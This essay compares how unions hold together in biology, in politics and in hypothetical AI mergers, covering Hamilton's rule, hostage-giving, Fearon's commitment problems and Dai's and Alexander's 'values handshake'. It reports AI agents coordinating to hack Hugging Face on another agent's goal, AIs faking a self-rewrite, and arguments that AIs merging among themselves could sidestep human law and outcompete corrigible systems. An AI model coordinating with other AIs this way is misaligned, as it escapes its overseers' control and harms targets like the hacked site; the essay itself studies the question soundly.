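# Shared fate and verified commitment as foundations of union: biological, political and AI mergers compared

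## Three ways to hold a union together

A union is a lasting unit made up of agents that could previously act alone. The cells of an animal descend from ancestors that lived as single cells. England and Scotland were separate kingdoms that came to share a monarch and later a parliament. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect advanced AI systems to form unions too, by replacing themselves with one system that pursues a compromise between their goals.

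In all of these unions, members benefit from joining because a larger body can defend itself better, divide its labour and stop using resources on conflict between its parts. But once the others have joined, each member may do even better by taking its share of the benefits and holding back its own contribution. If the members can foresee this, the union may never form. Cells and dynasties have found ways around this problem, and AI systems may have a third. Researchers disagree about how much the biological and political cases apply to AI.

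### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing what the other will choose. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual points, with the row player's score first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

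If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so two players who each look after their own score get 1 point apiece when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the conventional names for the four payoffs: temptation (T, here 5), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and sucker (S, 0).

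In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) defined the game by two conditions, T > R > P > S and R > (S + T)/2. The second condition means that players do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating, since R is 3 and (S + T)/2 is 2.5. Axelrod and Hamilton also noted that the two sides can play for different things. The analysis applies to two bacteria, two primates, or a colony of bacteria and its primate host, as long as each side's payoffs fall in the right order. A point can stand for offspring, territory or progress towards whatever an AI system aims at.

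Their paper concerned repeated play, in which the same partners meet again and a cheat can expect retaliation. Repetition helps a good deal in ordinary life, but it helps less in forming a union, because a member that has handed over its army, or its ability to reproduce alone, may have nothing left to retaliate with. The one-shot game is the better model for that moment, and the game itself has to change for the members to cooperate.

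### Partners that can reproduce only together

Suppose the two players cannot keep their own scores and must split the total equally. Two cooperators still get 3 each. A lone defector scores 5 and the partner scores 0, so each gets 2.5. Two defectors get 1 each. Each player now gets more by cooperating, whatever the other does, even without promises or supervision.

Organisms have a shared fate when what helps or harms one member's survival and reproduction does the same to the others, as happens when two organisms can leave descendants only together. Shared fate is the strongly positive end of fitness interdependence, the degree to which organisms raise or lower each other's success in replicating their genes. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* explains that this relation can be positive, negative (as between predator and prey) or neutral, and that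 it can hold between unrelated organisms. Psychologists also use "shared fate" for a belief. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the term for people's perception that their outcomes rise together, which makes them readier to help one another in times of need. The biological condition does not depend on this perception, which can be wrong.

For example, *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids and pass from a mother to her young, so a strain that weakened its host would have fewer young aphids to live in. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* uses aphids and *Buchnera* as an example of unrelated organisms joining into a higher-level unit.

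When this process runs to completion, biologists call it a major evolutionary transition, in which independently reproducing organisms or genes become parts of a new individual. The usual examples are the eukaryotic cell (the complex kind found in animals and plants, which arose when one cell engulfed another), the multicellular body, and the insect colony with a worker caste. Bourke (2023) also treats these as the central examples in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose book made the idea famous, had a longer list, from the linking of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes to the passage from primate societies to human ones. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines a transition by the loss of the parts' earlier ability to replicate independently. After the transition, selection acts mainly on the whole.

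Bourke follows the biologist David Queller in separating unions of relatives, such as the cells of one body or the bees in a hive, from unions of unrelated partners, such as the two ancestors of the eukaryotic cell. Two AI systems with different makers and goals look more like the unrelated partners, so the eukaryotic cell is a closer precedent for them than the beehive.

Shared fate is rarely complete, though. In sexual species, genes in the nucleus and genes in the organelles, which descend from the engulfed partner, can still have different interests. Bourke lists inheritance of organelles from only one parent as the arrangement that controls this conflict. Among ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, which would often benefit the worker's genes at the queen's expense. Other workers prevent this, in many species by eating the eggs, a behaviour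 biologists call worker policing.

### Pledges and punishment

Worker policing is a form of enforcement, which penalizes a breach after the fact through punishment, forfeit or force. Enforcement leaves the players' interests unchanged but adds a penalty to one of the moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that anyone who defects also forfeits more than 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns less than the 3 points that cooperation would have earned, and defecting against a defector earns less than zero, so cooperation is the better choice in both cases.

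The forfeit can be a pledge, something of value that a party puts at risk to back a promise. Rulers have used hostages in this way, and have also tried to create some shared fate through royal marriages that would produce a common heir. In 1526 Francis I of France, then a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his release by promising in a treaty to give up Burgundy and by sending two young sons to Spain as hostages. Once free, Francis repudiated the treaty, and the boys stayed in captivity until 1530.

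In the game's terms, the forfeit was too small. A pledge restrains only someone who values it above the gain from breaking the promise, and the party holding it has to guess how much the other values it. Enforcement also takes ongoing effort, because somebody must notice a breach, be strong enough to punish it and still be willing to do so when the time comes.

### Partners that read each other's design

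A verified commitment is a promise the other party accepts because it has inspected the mechanism that will carry it out. A party that could do this would have less need of hostages. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that people get only glimpses of what others intend, from a face, a posture or a tone of voice, and so resort to more expensive tools such as contracts, treaties and audits. A computer program, by contrast, can at least in principle be read from beginning to end.

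The simplest case is a program called CliqueBot. Two players each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before moving. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. Two copies of CliqueBot therefore earn 3 points each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot faces defection and earns at most 1 point, so neither player gains by switching, even though the game is played only once and has no hostages or police.

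CliqueBot is also brittle. It defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code or is written in a different programming language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász et al., 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques" and constructs less brittle programs that cooperate based on a proof about the opponent's behaviour. Both results assume that the code each player displays is the code that will actually run. The rules of the game guarantee this, but between two real machines it could be false, and one of the parties has an interest in faking it.

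### The values handshake

An AI merger would apply verified commitment to a whole agent. Two or more AI systems would replace themselves with, or turn themselves into, one system that pursues a compromise of their goals. Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, gave an early statement of the idea in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message that begins with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which leaves them with the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends.

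Dai argued that two AI systems could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third system and giving it everything they had. The new system would serve a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes that represent what each parent aims at. Each parent would have to check the new system only once, during construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

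The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a version of this, the values handshake, in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking essay for April Fools' Day. In his example, humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. Both AIs calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. But a war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to face some third party, and might drive the loser to destroy everything. So both AIs rewrite themselves as a single successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60 to 40 mix, matching their odds of winning.

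A treaty that divided the universe would also avoid the war. Alexander gives two reasons for preferring the merger. Some resources may be better suited to paperclips and others to thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its best use without trading. A single owner also presents a united front to outsiders.

The story assumes that both AIs know the odds and agree on them, and that they are, in Alexander's phrase, "superintelligences that trusted each other". The trust matters more. If one AI rewrites itself while the other only pretends to, the first gives up its share of the universe for nothing, which game theorists call the sucker's payoff. The values handshake is therefore only as reliable as each AI's ability to verify that the other has rewritten itself.

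Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which argues that AIs will probably be able to coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than humans can, for example by merging their utility functions. Dai drew two consequences. The first concerns the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves by the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep that peace. The second is that a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, could apparently not merge with an AI that was not corrigible in the same way, and so might lose out to systems that merged freely. Dai presented all this as likely and asked readers whether they agreed.

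No AI merger has taken place. The nearest thing in current systems is coordination between agents that stay separate. Levine recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not a human. The agents did not replace themselves with a joint successor, but some appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to benefit the group. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) asks whether this apparent sacrifice is evidence that they valued helping the others for its own sake.

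Engineers routinely do something called "model merging", but it is a different operation. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a basic method in which an engineer averages the weights θ₁, θ₂, … θ_N of several models to get (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N)/N. The models do not bargain or inspect one another, and nothing guarantees that averaged weights will produce averaged goals. The method also assumes that all the models have the same architecture, which an AI from Earth and one from Andromeda would be very unlikely to share. The two ideas are easy to confuse. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge mentions shared utility functions and merged weights in quick succession.

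### Why reason by analogy

There are no AI mergers to observe, so people have compared them to existing unions. Dai used companies, and Millidge uses empires and animals. A pharaoh who wants to conquer more land has to appoint a general, who may decide to become pharaoh, and this risk limits the empire's size. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge suggests that removing this limit might resemble the step from single cells to multicellular bodies, with "mind cancer" as the corresponding disease, but warns that this part of the talk is speculative.

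Some biologists have drawn the connection to AI themselves. Paul Rainey, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), considers whether humans are poised to undergo a further transition with AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend an earlier paper on the danger of AI systems that evolve by natural selection. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of this kind would be a serious threat, but thinks they overstate how close it is.

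These comparisons can mislead because the same outcome can have different causes. *Buchnera* does not check whether its aphid is trustworthy, and Charles V could not see what Francis was thinking. Either case applies to AI only if what held the partners together, or failed to, would also be present between AI systems.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, as the split scores and the forfeits do above, but cannot show that the assumptions hold anywhere. Comparisons between species show which conditions tend to accompany lasting unions, though cause and consequence are hard to separate after millions of years. Laboratory evolution gives better evidence about causes, because the experimenter sets the conditions and watches generations of microbes respond. The historical record of marriages, hostages and wars concerns agents who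 could plan ahead and lie, as AI systems might, but rulers chose their allies for reasons that also affected whether the peace would last. Tests on AI systems give the most direct evidence on whether one party can find out what another will do. So far they mostly involve people or their tools examining today's models, which differs from two superintelligences examining each other.

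## Models of shared reproduction

Natural selection can join a *Buchnera* bacterium to its aphid even though neither can assess the other, because a trait that leads to more copies of itself becomes more common whatever its bearers know. Traits that help a partner but reduce the helper's own reproduction are harder to explain. Biologists have built models to work out when such traits spread, and when the help becomes extensive enough to turn separate organisms into one.

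### Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton, later Axelrod's co-author, published the basic result in 1964. Suppose a gene makes its bearer help another organism. The helper has c fewer offspring as a result, and the recipient has b more. If the recipient is likelier than average to carry the same gene, some of the extra offspring will carry it too. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier. It is 1 if the recipient always carries the same version of the gene as the helper, and 0 if the recipient is no likelier to carry it than a random member of the population. The gene gains rb through recipients and loses c through helpers, so it spreads when

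rb > c

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, derive this from the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. If pᵢ is the frequency of the gene in individual i and wᵢ is that individual's number of offspring, the gene's frequency in the whole population changes in one generation by

Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. So the gene spreads if its carriers have more offspring than average. An individual's offspring depend on its own genes and on those of its partner, whose gene frequency is pᵢ′:

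wᵢ = α − c·pᵢ + b·pᵢ′ + eᵢ

The constant α is a baseline, and eᵢ is a remainder that does not vary with pᵢ. Putting the second equation into the first gives a covariance of −c·Var(pᵢ) + b·Cov(pᵢ′, pᵢ), where Var is the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ. Relatedness is defined as r = Cov(pᵢ′, pᵢ) / Var(pᵢ), so

Δp = (rb − c) · Var(pᵢ) / w̄

The average number of offspring is positive, and so is the variance as long as individuals differ. The gene therefore spreads exactly when rb > c.

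The cells of an animal's body all descend from one fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations r = 1 and Hamilton's rule becomes b > c. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Selection favours the cell's work whenever it adds more to the body's reproduction than the cell could have achieved alone. Bourke points out that such a cell is equally related to its sister cells and to any offspring of its own, so there is no conflict over which of them should reproduce.

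For unrelated partners, r = 0 and Hamilton's rule, rb > c, becomes 0 > c, so the size of the benefit to the partner makes no difference. Helping can spread only if c is negative, which means that the helper ends up with more offspring by helping. A union of unrelated partners therefore needs some arrangement that returns the benefit of helping to the helper.

Biologists have argued for decades about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) notes a consensus that the classical version works when the effects of social behaviour are linear and independent, so that help is worth the same whatever the recipient does. Later derivations cover every case by letting b and c vary with the make-up of the population, but b and c may then no longer measure the effect of any particular act.

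This matters for partners who achieve more together than separately. In a model that Okasha and Martens analyse, a helper loses C and gives its partner B, and two helpers who meet each get a bonus D. If the partners are unrelated, helping spreads when pD > C, where p is the share of helpers in the population. With C = 1 and D = 2, it spreads if more than half the population already helps, and otherwise dies out. If the partners have relatedness r = 0.25 and B = 1, the threshold falls from a half to a sixth. So unrelated partners can sustain such cooperation once it is common, but a little relatedness makes it much easier to start. The simple rule may still be a good guide in many cases. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that it made accurate predictions for evolving robots whose genes interacted in ways the usual derivation leaves out.

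West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) argue in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that a major transition requires negligible conflict inside the group as well as the loss of independent reproduction. In a species where both sexes have two parents, a young insect may be able to either breed or help its mother raise more young. If its mother mates with one male for life, the insect is related by 1/2 to both its siblings and its own offspring. It then passes on the most copies of its genes by doing whichever produces more young, which is also best for the colony.

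If the mother's later young have a different father, they are half-siblings, related to the insect by 1/4. Helping is then better for the insect only if it produces more than twice as many young as breeding would. If helping produces one and a half times as many, the colony gains, but the insect would pass on more genes by breeding. A larger benefit can still make helping worthwhile, but the interests of insect and colony still differ. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness in a major transition.

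### Unions of relatives and unions of strangers

Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, calls unions of relatives fraternal and unions of unrelated partners egalitarian. The two differ in several ways:

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and organelles, genes in a chromosome |
| Members | Alike and exchangeable | Unlike and not exchangeable |
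| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Do some members give up reproducing? | Yes | No |
| Control of conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

Hamilton's rule explains the difference in reproduction. A skin cell can leave reproduction to the eggs or sperm because they carry its genes. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the organelle that supplies most of a complex cell's energy, was unrelated to its host, so if it had stopped dividing, it would have had no other way to pass on its genes.

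Both partners in an egalitarian union must keep reproducing. Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015) explain in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* that a mechanism unites the partners' interests by letting each reproduce only if the other does too. The partners do not need to be closely related, and a bacterium and an animal cannot be.

According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, fraternal transitions require the evolution of traits that control how much groups mix, such as the number of founders, while egalitarian transitions require traits that make separate lineages travel to the next generation together.

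### Fitness interdependence

Relatedness and joint reproduction are sources of fitness interdependence, the effect organisms have on each other's genetic success. Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, compare it to a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car have a shared fate because they rise and fall together. People in nearby cars mostly move together, and people in opposite cars move in opposite directions.

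Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, use a version of Hamilton's rule that covers unrelated partners. An organism's stake in its partner, s, measures how far the partner's success adds to its own. Helping pays when

sb > c

If s is 0.5, helping pays when the benefit to the partner, b, is more than twice the cost, c. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, under which helping a stranger pays only if the net cost is negative, counting every effect on the helper, including any benefit that comes back. If sb comes back, the net cost is c − sb, which is negative exactly when sb > c.

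The partner does not have to return the favour on purpose, or even be aware of the helper. But one partner can have a large stake in another that has little stake in it, and stakes can change. Barclay and colleagues give the example of an individual that is about to leave a group and so has less stake in the remaining members. A lasting union needs a high stake on both sides, and something that keeps it high from one generation to the next.

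### How interests become aligned

Most animals start life as a single cell, and this bottleneck restores full relatedness among the body's cells in every generation. If ten unrelated cells founded each body and contributed equally to it, a cell's average relatedness to the whole body, counting itself, would be 1/10. Selection would then favor a cell's work for the common good only if the body gained more than ten times what the cell gave up.

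The bottleneck also limits how much a mutant cell can gain by multiplying at the body's expense, as cancer cells do. If its descendants do not include eggs or sperm, they die with the body. If they do, an offspring that inherits the mutation carries it in every cell, so the mutant cells no longer have normal neighbours to exploit. The bottleneck thus increases variation between bodies while reducing it among the cells within each body. Ryan and colleagues argue that selection among cells can in this way produce a system in which selection acts mainly on bodies.

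#### Vertical transmission

Vertical transmission, in which a symbiont passes from a host to the host's offspring, can align the interests of unrelated partners. In an illustration with invented numbers, a symbiont sends a share v of its offspring to its host's young and the remaining share, 1 − v, to hosts outside the family. A mutant strain then appears that harms its host. The harm raises the strain's spread to outside hosts by a fraction g, perhaps because the strain multiplies faster and sheds more cells. It also lowers the strain's transmission to the host's young by a fraction h, because a sick host has fewer young.

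For every offspring that the ordinary strain leaves, the mutant leaves

(1 − v)(1 + g) + v(1 − h) = 1 + (1 − v)g − vh

Harming the host therefore benefits the mutant when (1 − v)g > vh. Let g = 0.5 and h = 0.2. If v = 0.9, the mutant gains 0.05 and loses 0.18, so it leaves 0.87 offspring for each one the ordinary strain leaves, and it dies out. If v = 0.2 and the damage to the host is the same, it gains 0.40 and loses 0.04, so it leaves 1.36 and spreads. The threshold is v = g/(g + h), or about 0.71 with these numbers. If v = 1, a mutant that harms the host cannot spread, however large g is.

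The example assumes that each host carries a single strain, and this assumption matters a great deal. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* used equations and simulations and found that symbionts' cooperation with their hosts depended mainly on how closely related the symbionts within a host were to one another. Vertical transmission mattered mostly because it affected that relatedness.

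To see why, suppose each host in the example instead carries n unrelated strains in equal numbers, and only one is harmful. That strain keeps its whole gain in outside spread but causes only 1/n of the damage, so it benefits from harming the host when (1 − v)g > vh/n. With four strains and v = 0.9, the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.045, which is less than the gain of 0.05. The strain now benefits from harming the host, even though it still sends nine-tenths of its offspring through the host's young.

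A symbiont in an egalitarian union can be unrelated to its host and still need to be closely related to the other symbionts in that host. If only a few symbionts enter each egg, those that share a host will tend to be close relatives, much as the single-cell bottleneck makes the cells of a body closely related.

#### Suppressing competition inside the group

Even when v = 1, one strain could gain by crowding the others out of the host's eggs. Mechanisms that suppress internal competition prevent such gains. If no member can increase its share of the group's reproduction, each can do better only by increasing the total, as when the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have to split their combined score equally.

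Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair when each of an organism's two copies of a gene has the same chance of ending up in them. A gene can then leave more copies only by helping the whole organism reproduce. Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in life, so cells elsewhere in the body that multiply at its expense can't pass their genes to the next generation.

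Such a mechanism can remove one conflict and create another. When offspring inherit organelles only from the mother, different organelle lineages no longer compete inside the same cell, but the organelles' genes gain nothing from sons. In some plants, organelle genes make the male parts sterile, which benefits them but harms genes in the nucleus.

Researchers disagree about how much the suppression of competition contributed to the major transitions. West and colleagues think it played a limited part in unions of relatives, apart from worker policing among ants, bees and wasps. Clones and lifelong monogamous families had little competition to suppress. Complete suppression is also hard to evolve, because each increase tends to bring a smaller benefit than the last, so selection often stops partway. West and colleagues are less sure about the role of suppression in unions between species.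 Legumes, for example, give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more. This can sustain cooperation even among unrelated bacteria, but it may leave too much conflict for a full union.

*Collective action in the fraternal transitions* gives coercion a larger role, proposing that it explains why members help in the largest insect colonies and animal bodies. So many members of these groups do the same work that the group could easily manage without any one of them, which makes it puzzling that selection should favour each one's help.

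*Eusociality through conflict dissolution* presents a mathematical model in which coercion eventually becomes unnecessary. A mother first manipulates some of her offspring into helping. Selection then favours mothers that specialise in reproduction, since they have helpers to support them. As mothers become more fertile, help produces more young, until the offspring pass on more genes by helping than by breeding and would help without being manipulated. The model shows that enforcement can lead to shared interests, but not that ants or bees evolved this way.

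#### Losing the ability to live alone

A member that cannot reproduce outside the group cannot gain by leaving. This dependence often seems to follow from specialisation, as when the queens of some termites lost the ability to feed their own young. It can also arise by chance, when small populations of asexual symbionts lose useful genes and the host evolves to take over the missing functions.

In *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, Nguyen and van Baalen (2020) modelled why a symbiont would give up independence when being able to live either way seems advantageous. In their model, symbionts reproduce both outside and inside hosts, and must find a host before joining it. If finding hosts does not reduce reproduction, a symbiont that can live alone always wins out. If it does, selection can remove the ability to reproduce alone, but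 only when life inside the host is productive enough. Nguyen and van Baalen conclude that partial dependence should be the rule.

In these models, symbionts can become completely dependent on a host even without vertical transmission, sometimes by exploiting the host. Dependence therefore does not guarantee shared fate. Many parasites harm the hosts they cannot live without. West and colleagues give the milder case of *Melipona* bees, which depend on their colonies even though 5 to 14 percent of individuals develop as would-be queens, far more than the colony can use. In social aphids, by contrast, conflict within the colony is negligible, but queens can still breed without their soldiers.

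### What the models assume

These mechanisms also have to evolve, and natural selection cannot favor them for the benefits of a future union. Ryan and colleagues suggest that they evolve together with the cooperation they support. Suppose a mutation makes organisms interact mostly with copies of themselves. Helping is more beneficial among these organisms than in the rest of the population, so genes for helping spread among them. These organisms then have more offspring, which also inherit the mutation. Both traits become more common, and each makes the other more beneficial.

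According to West and colleagues, any such mechanism can spread only if it brings an immediate advantage. Leaf-cutter ants remove foreign fungus from their gardens because mixed strains reduce the harvest. Over many generations this also aligns the interests of the ants and their fungus more closely, but that effect cannot explain why the habit first spread. The two accounts are compatible if cooperation brings benefits quickly enough and the genes for the mechanism and the genes for helping still tend to occur in the same organisms.

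The biologist Jacobus Boomsma, whose work Bourke reviews, argues that irreversible helping evolves when its gains consistently exceed its losses over many generations, in groups that admit no new genes after their founding. He calls the founders' bond "lifetime commitment", meaning that the partners stay together for life, though they make no promise. He applies the phrase to the nucleus and organelles of a cell as well as to a pair of insects.

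The models also need heritable variation. If all individuals carry the same version of a gene, the variance in Hamilton's rule is zero and selection cannot change the gene's frequency, whatever the costs and benefits. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that selection can likewise act on groups as wholes only if they differ in ways that affect their reproduction and pass those differences on. When partners separate and find new ones each generation, a successful combination leaves no offspring that resemble it.

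Finally, some groups have to fail. In the example with v = 0.9 and one strain per host, the harmful strain leaves 0.87 offspring for each one the ordinary strain leaves. Its numbers relative to the ordinary strain fall to about a quarter of their starting level after ten generations, and to less than a thousandth after fifty. Many hosts sicken in the meantime, and nothing in the model protects them. Selection produces reliable partners by removing the lineages of unreliable ones, so it does not protect a pair that joins only once, as two AI systems might.

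The theory is also weakest for unions between different species. West and colleagues note that biologists have no formal theory of what would eliminate conflict between such partners. Their best candidate is vertical transmission of closely related symbionts, but they describe many of their ideas as tentative.

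## Models of agreements between parties who cannot read each other

Natural selection needs many lineages and many generations to produce reliable partners, whereas two rulers considering an alliance have one decision to make and may not survive a mistake. Unlike bacteria, each ruler can foresee what the other will be tempted to do and take precautions, but each can also lie.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why such parties sometimes fight when an agreement would leave both better off, and found two main obstacles to agreement. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and may gain by misrepresenting them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can prevent this. Parties can face either obstacle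 without the other.

### The range of possible deals

Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can go to war instead. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any division that gives each side more than $30 is therefore better for both than war.

More generally, let p be the probability that state A would defeat state B, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the value of what is at stake. On average A gets p − a from war and B gets 1 − p − b. Both prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

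p − a < x < p + b

The width of this range is a + b, so if fighting is costly, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the stakes, with an added payment if necessary. Under these assumptions, if rational states go to war, something must have prevented them from finding a deal in the range or from keeping it.

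### Private information

If each side in the $100 example is certain it would win, each values war at $80 and no division of the $100 satisfies both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and showing them Japan's war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

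States that agree on the odds of winning a war may still not know each other's costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that A and B are again dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost A $20. A thinks war is equally likely to cost B $10 or $50, so fighting would bring B either $40 or nothing on average. A makes one demand, and B must accept it or fight. B would accept a demand for $59 in either case. It would accept a demand for $99 only if its costs were high, and otherwise it would fight, which would bring A $30 on average. The larger demand therefore brings A an average of (99 + 30)/2 = $64.50, which is more than $59, so A makes it despite the 50% chance of war.

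B cannot remove the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would announce the same thing if they were high. German leaders discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 partly for this reason, and their foreign secretary expected only "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by taking steps that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but these steps can bring war closer.

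### The commitment problem

Fearon isolates the commitment problem by imagining two gunslingers who understand each other perfectly. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

Dai gave an example with numbers in the discussion that followed the 2019 post on coordination between AIs. Everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that war would cost each side $1 trillion. The two could roll a ten-sided die instead. On nine of the faces A takes over B, and on the tenth B stays independent. The odds are the same as in a war, and each side saves $1 trillion. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway. B's chance of being conquered is then

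0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

Suppose control of B is worth $20 trillion to each side. The average results, in trillions of dollars, are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 17 | 1 |
| Die roll that both sides honour | 18 | 2 |
| Die roll, with A attacking if it loses | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both sides would do better by honouring the result of the roll than by going to war. But B can foresee that A would attack after losing, so B prefers to fight at once. B would also be tempted to fight after losing the roll, because it would get nothing by surrendering and an average of $1 trillion by fighting.

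B might instead agree to a takeover in return for compensation. Any payment between $1 trillion and $3 trillion would leave both sides better off than war. But Dai pointed out that A could take the money back once it controlled B.

Some divisions need no enforcement. If A already holds $18 trillion of the $20 trillion, and its chance of winning a war for the whole is still 0.9, attacking would leave it with only $17 trillion on average after the $1 trillion cost of war, so it does better by keeping the deal. But if B's concessions raised A's chance of victory to 0.99, attacking would leave A with $18.8 trillion on average, and the deal would collapse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more.

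Powell (2006) argues that wars over a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, are commitment problems and not a separate kind of war. A lottery can divide the chance of winning any prize, as long as the loser will honour the result. Fearon reports that Mafia dons apparently avoided costly wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. A family that lost one contract was probably still strong enough to defend itself and take part in the next draw, while B would have lost everything.

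The balance of power can also shift without any concession. If two states, A and B, share an income of 1 a year forever, and each values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, the whole stream is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning a war for it this year, but only a one-in-five chance from next year on. War costs each side 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, A can offer it next year only what it could then get by fighting, 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Even if A gives up all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B. So B attacks, although sharing the income equally forever would be worth 5 to each state.

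B attacks here because it expects peace on bad terms, even if it never expects A to invade. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and treats commitment problems as a greater danger than private information in that race. A member that hands its army over to a union causes an even sharper shift in power.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) suggested dividing a risky exchange into small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, each may wait for the other to pay. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. This works less well for a union if even the smallest useful step, such as handing over a fortress, greatly changes who would win a war.

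### Pledges

A party that cannot make a believable promise may lose a deal it wants. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would promise not to go to the police, but will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to make himself vulnerable by confessing to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail, or by committing such an act in front of him.

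*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) presents a formal model of how a pledge can make trust possible. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. The second player gains more by abusing it, so without a pledge the first player refuses to trust and both lose. If the second player can first pledge something they would forfeit by abusing trust, and they value it more than the gain from abuse, both do better by cooperating.

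Raub's simple model assumes that a breach always costs the giver the pledge. With a human hostage this is less certain. Let G be what a ruler would gain by breaking a treaty, H the value of the hostage to that ruler, and k the probability that the holder kills the hostage after a breach. The average loss from a breach is kH, so the hostage deters it only if

kH ≥ G

Suppose a ruler gives a hostage to guarantee that he will keep an agreement. Let G be his gain from breaking it, H the value he places on the hostage's life, and k the probability that the holder kills the hostage if he breaks it. If G = 10 and k = 1, H must be at least 10 to deter him. If k = 0.1, H must be at least 100, and the ruler may have nobody whose life is worth that much to him.

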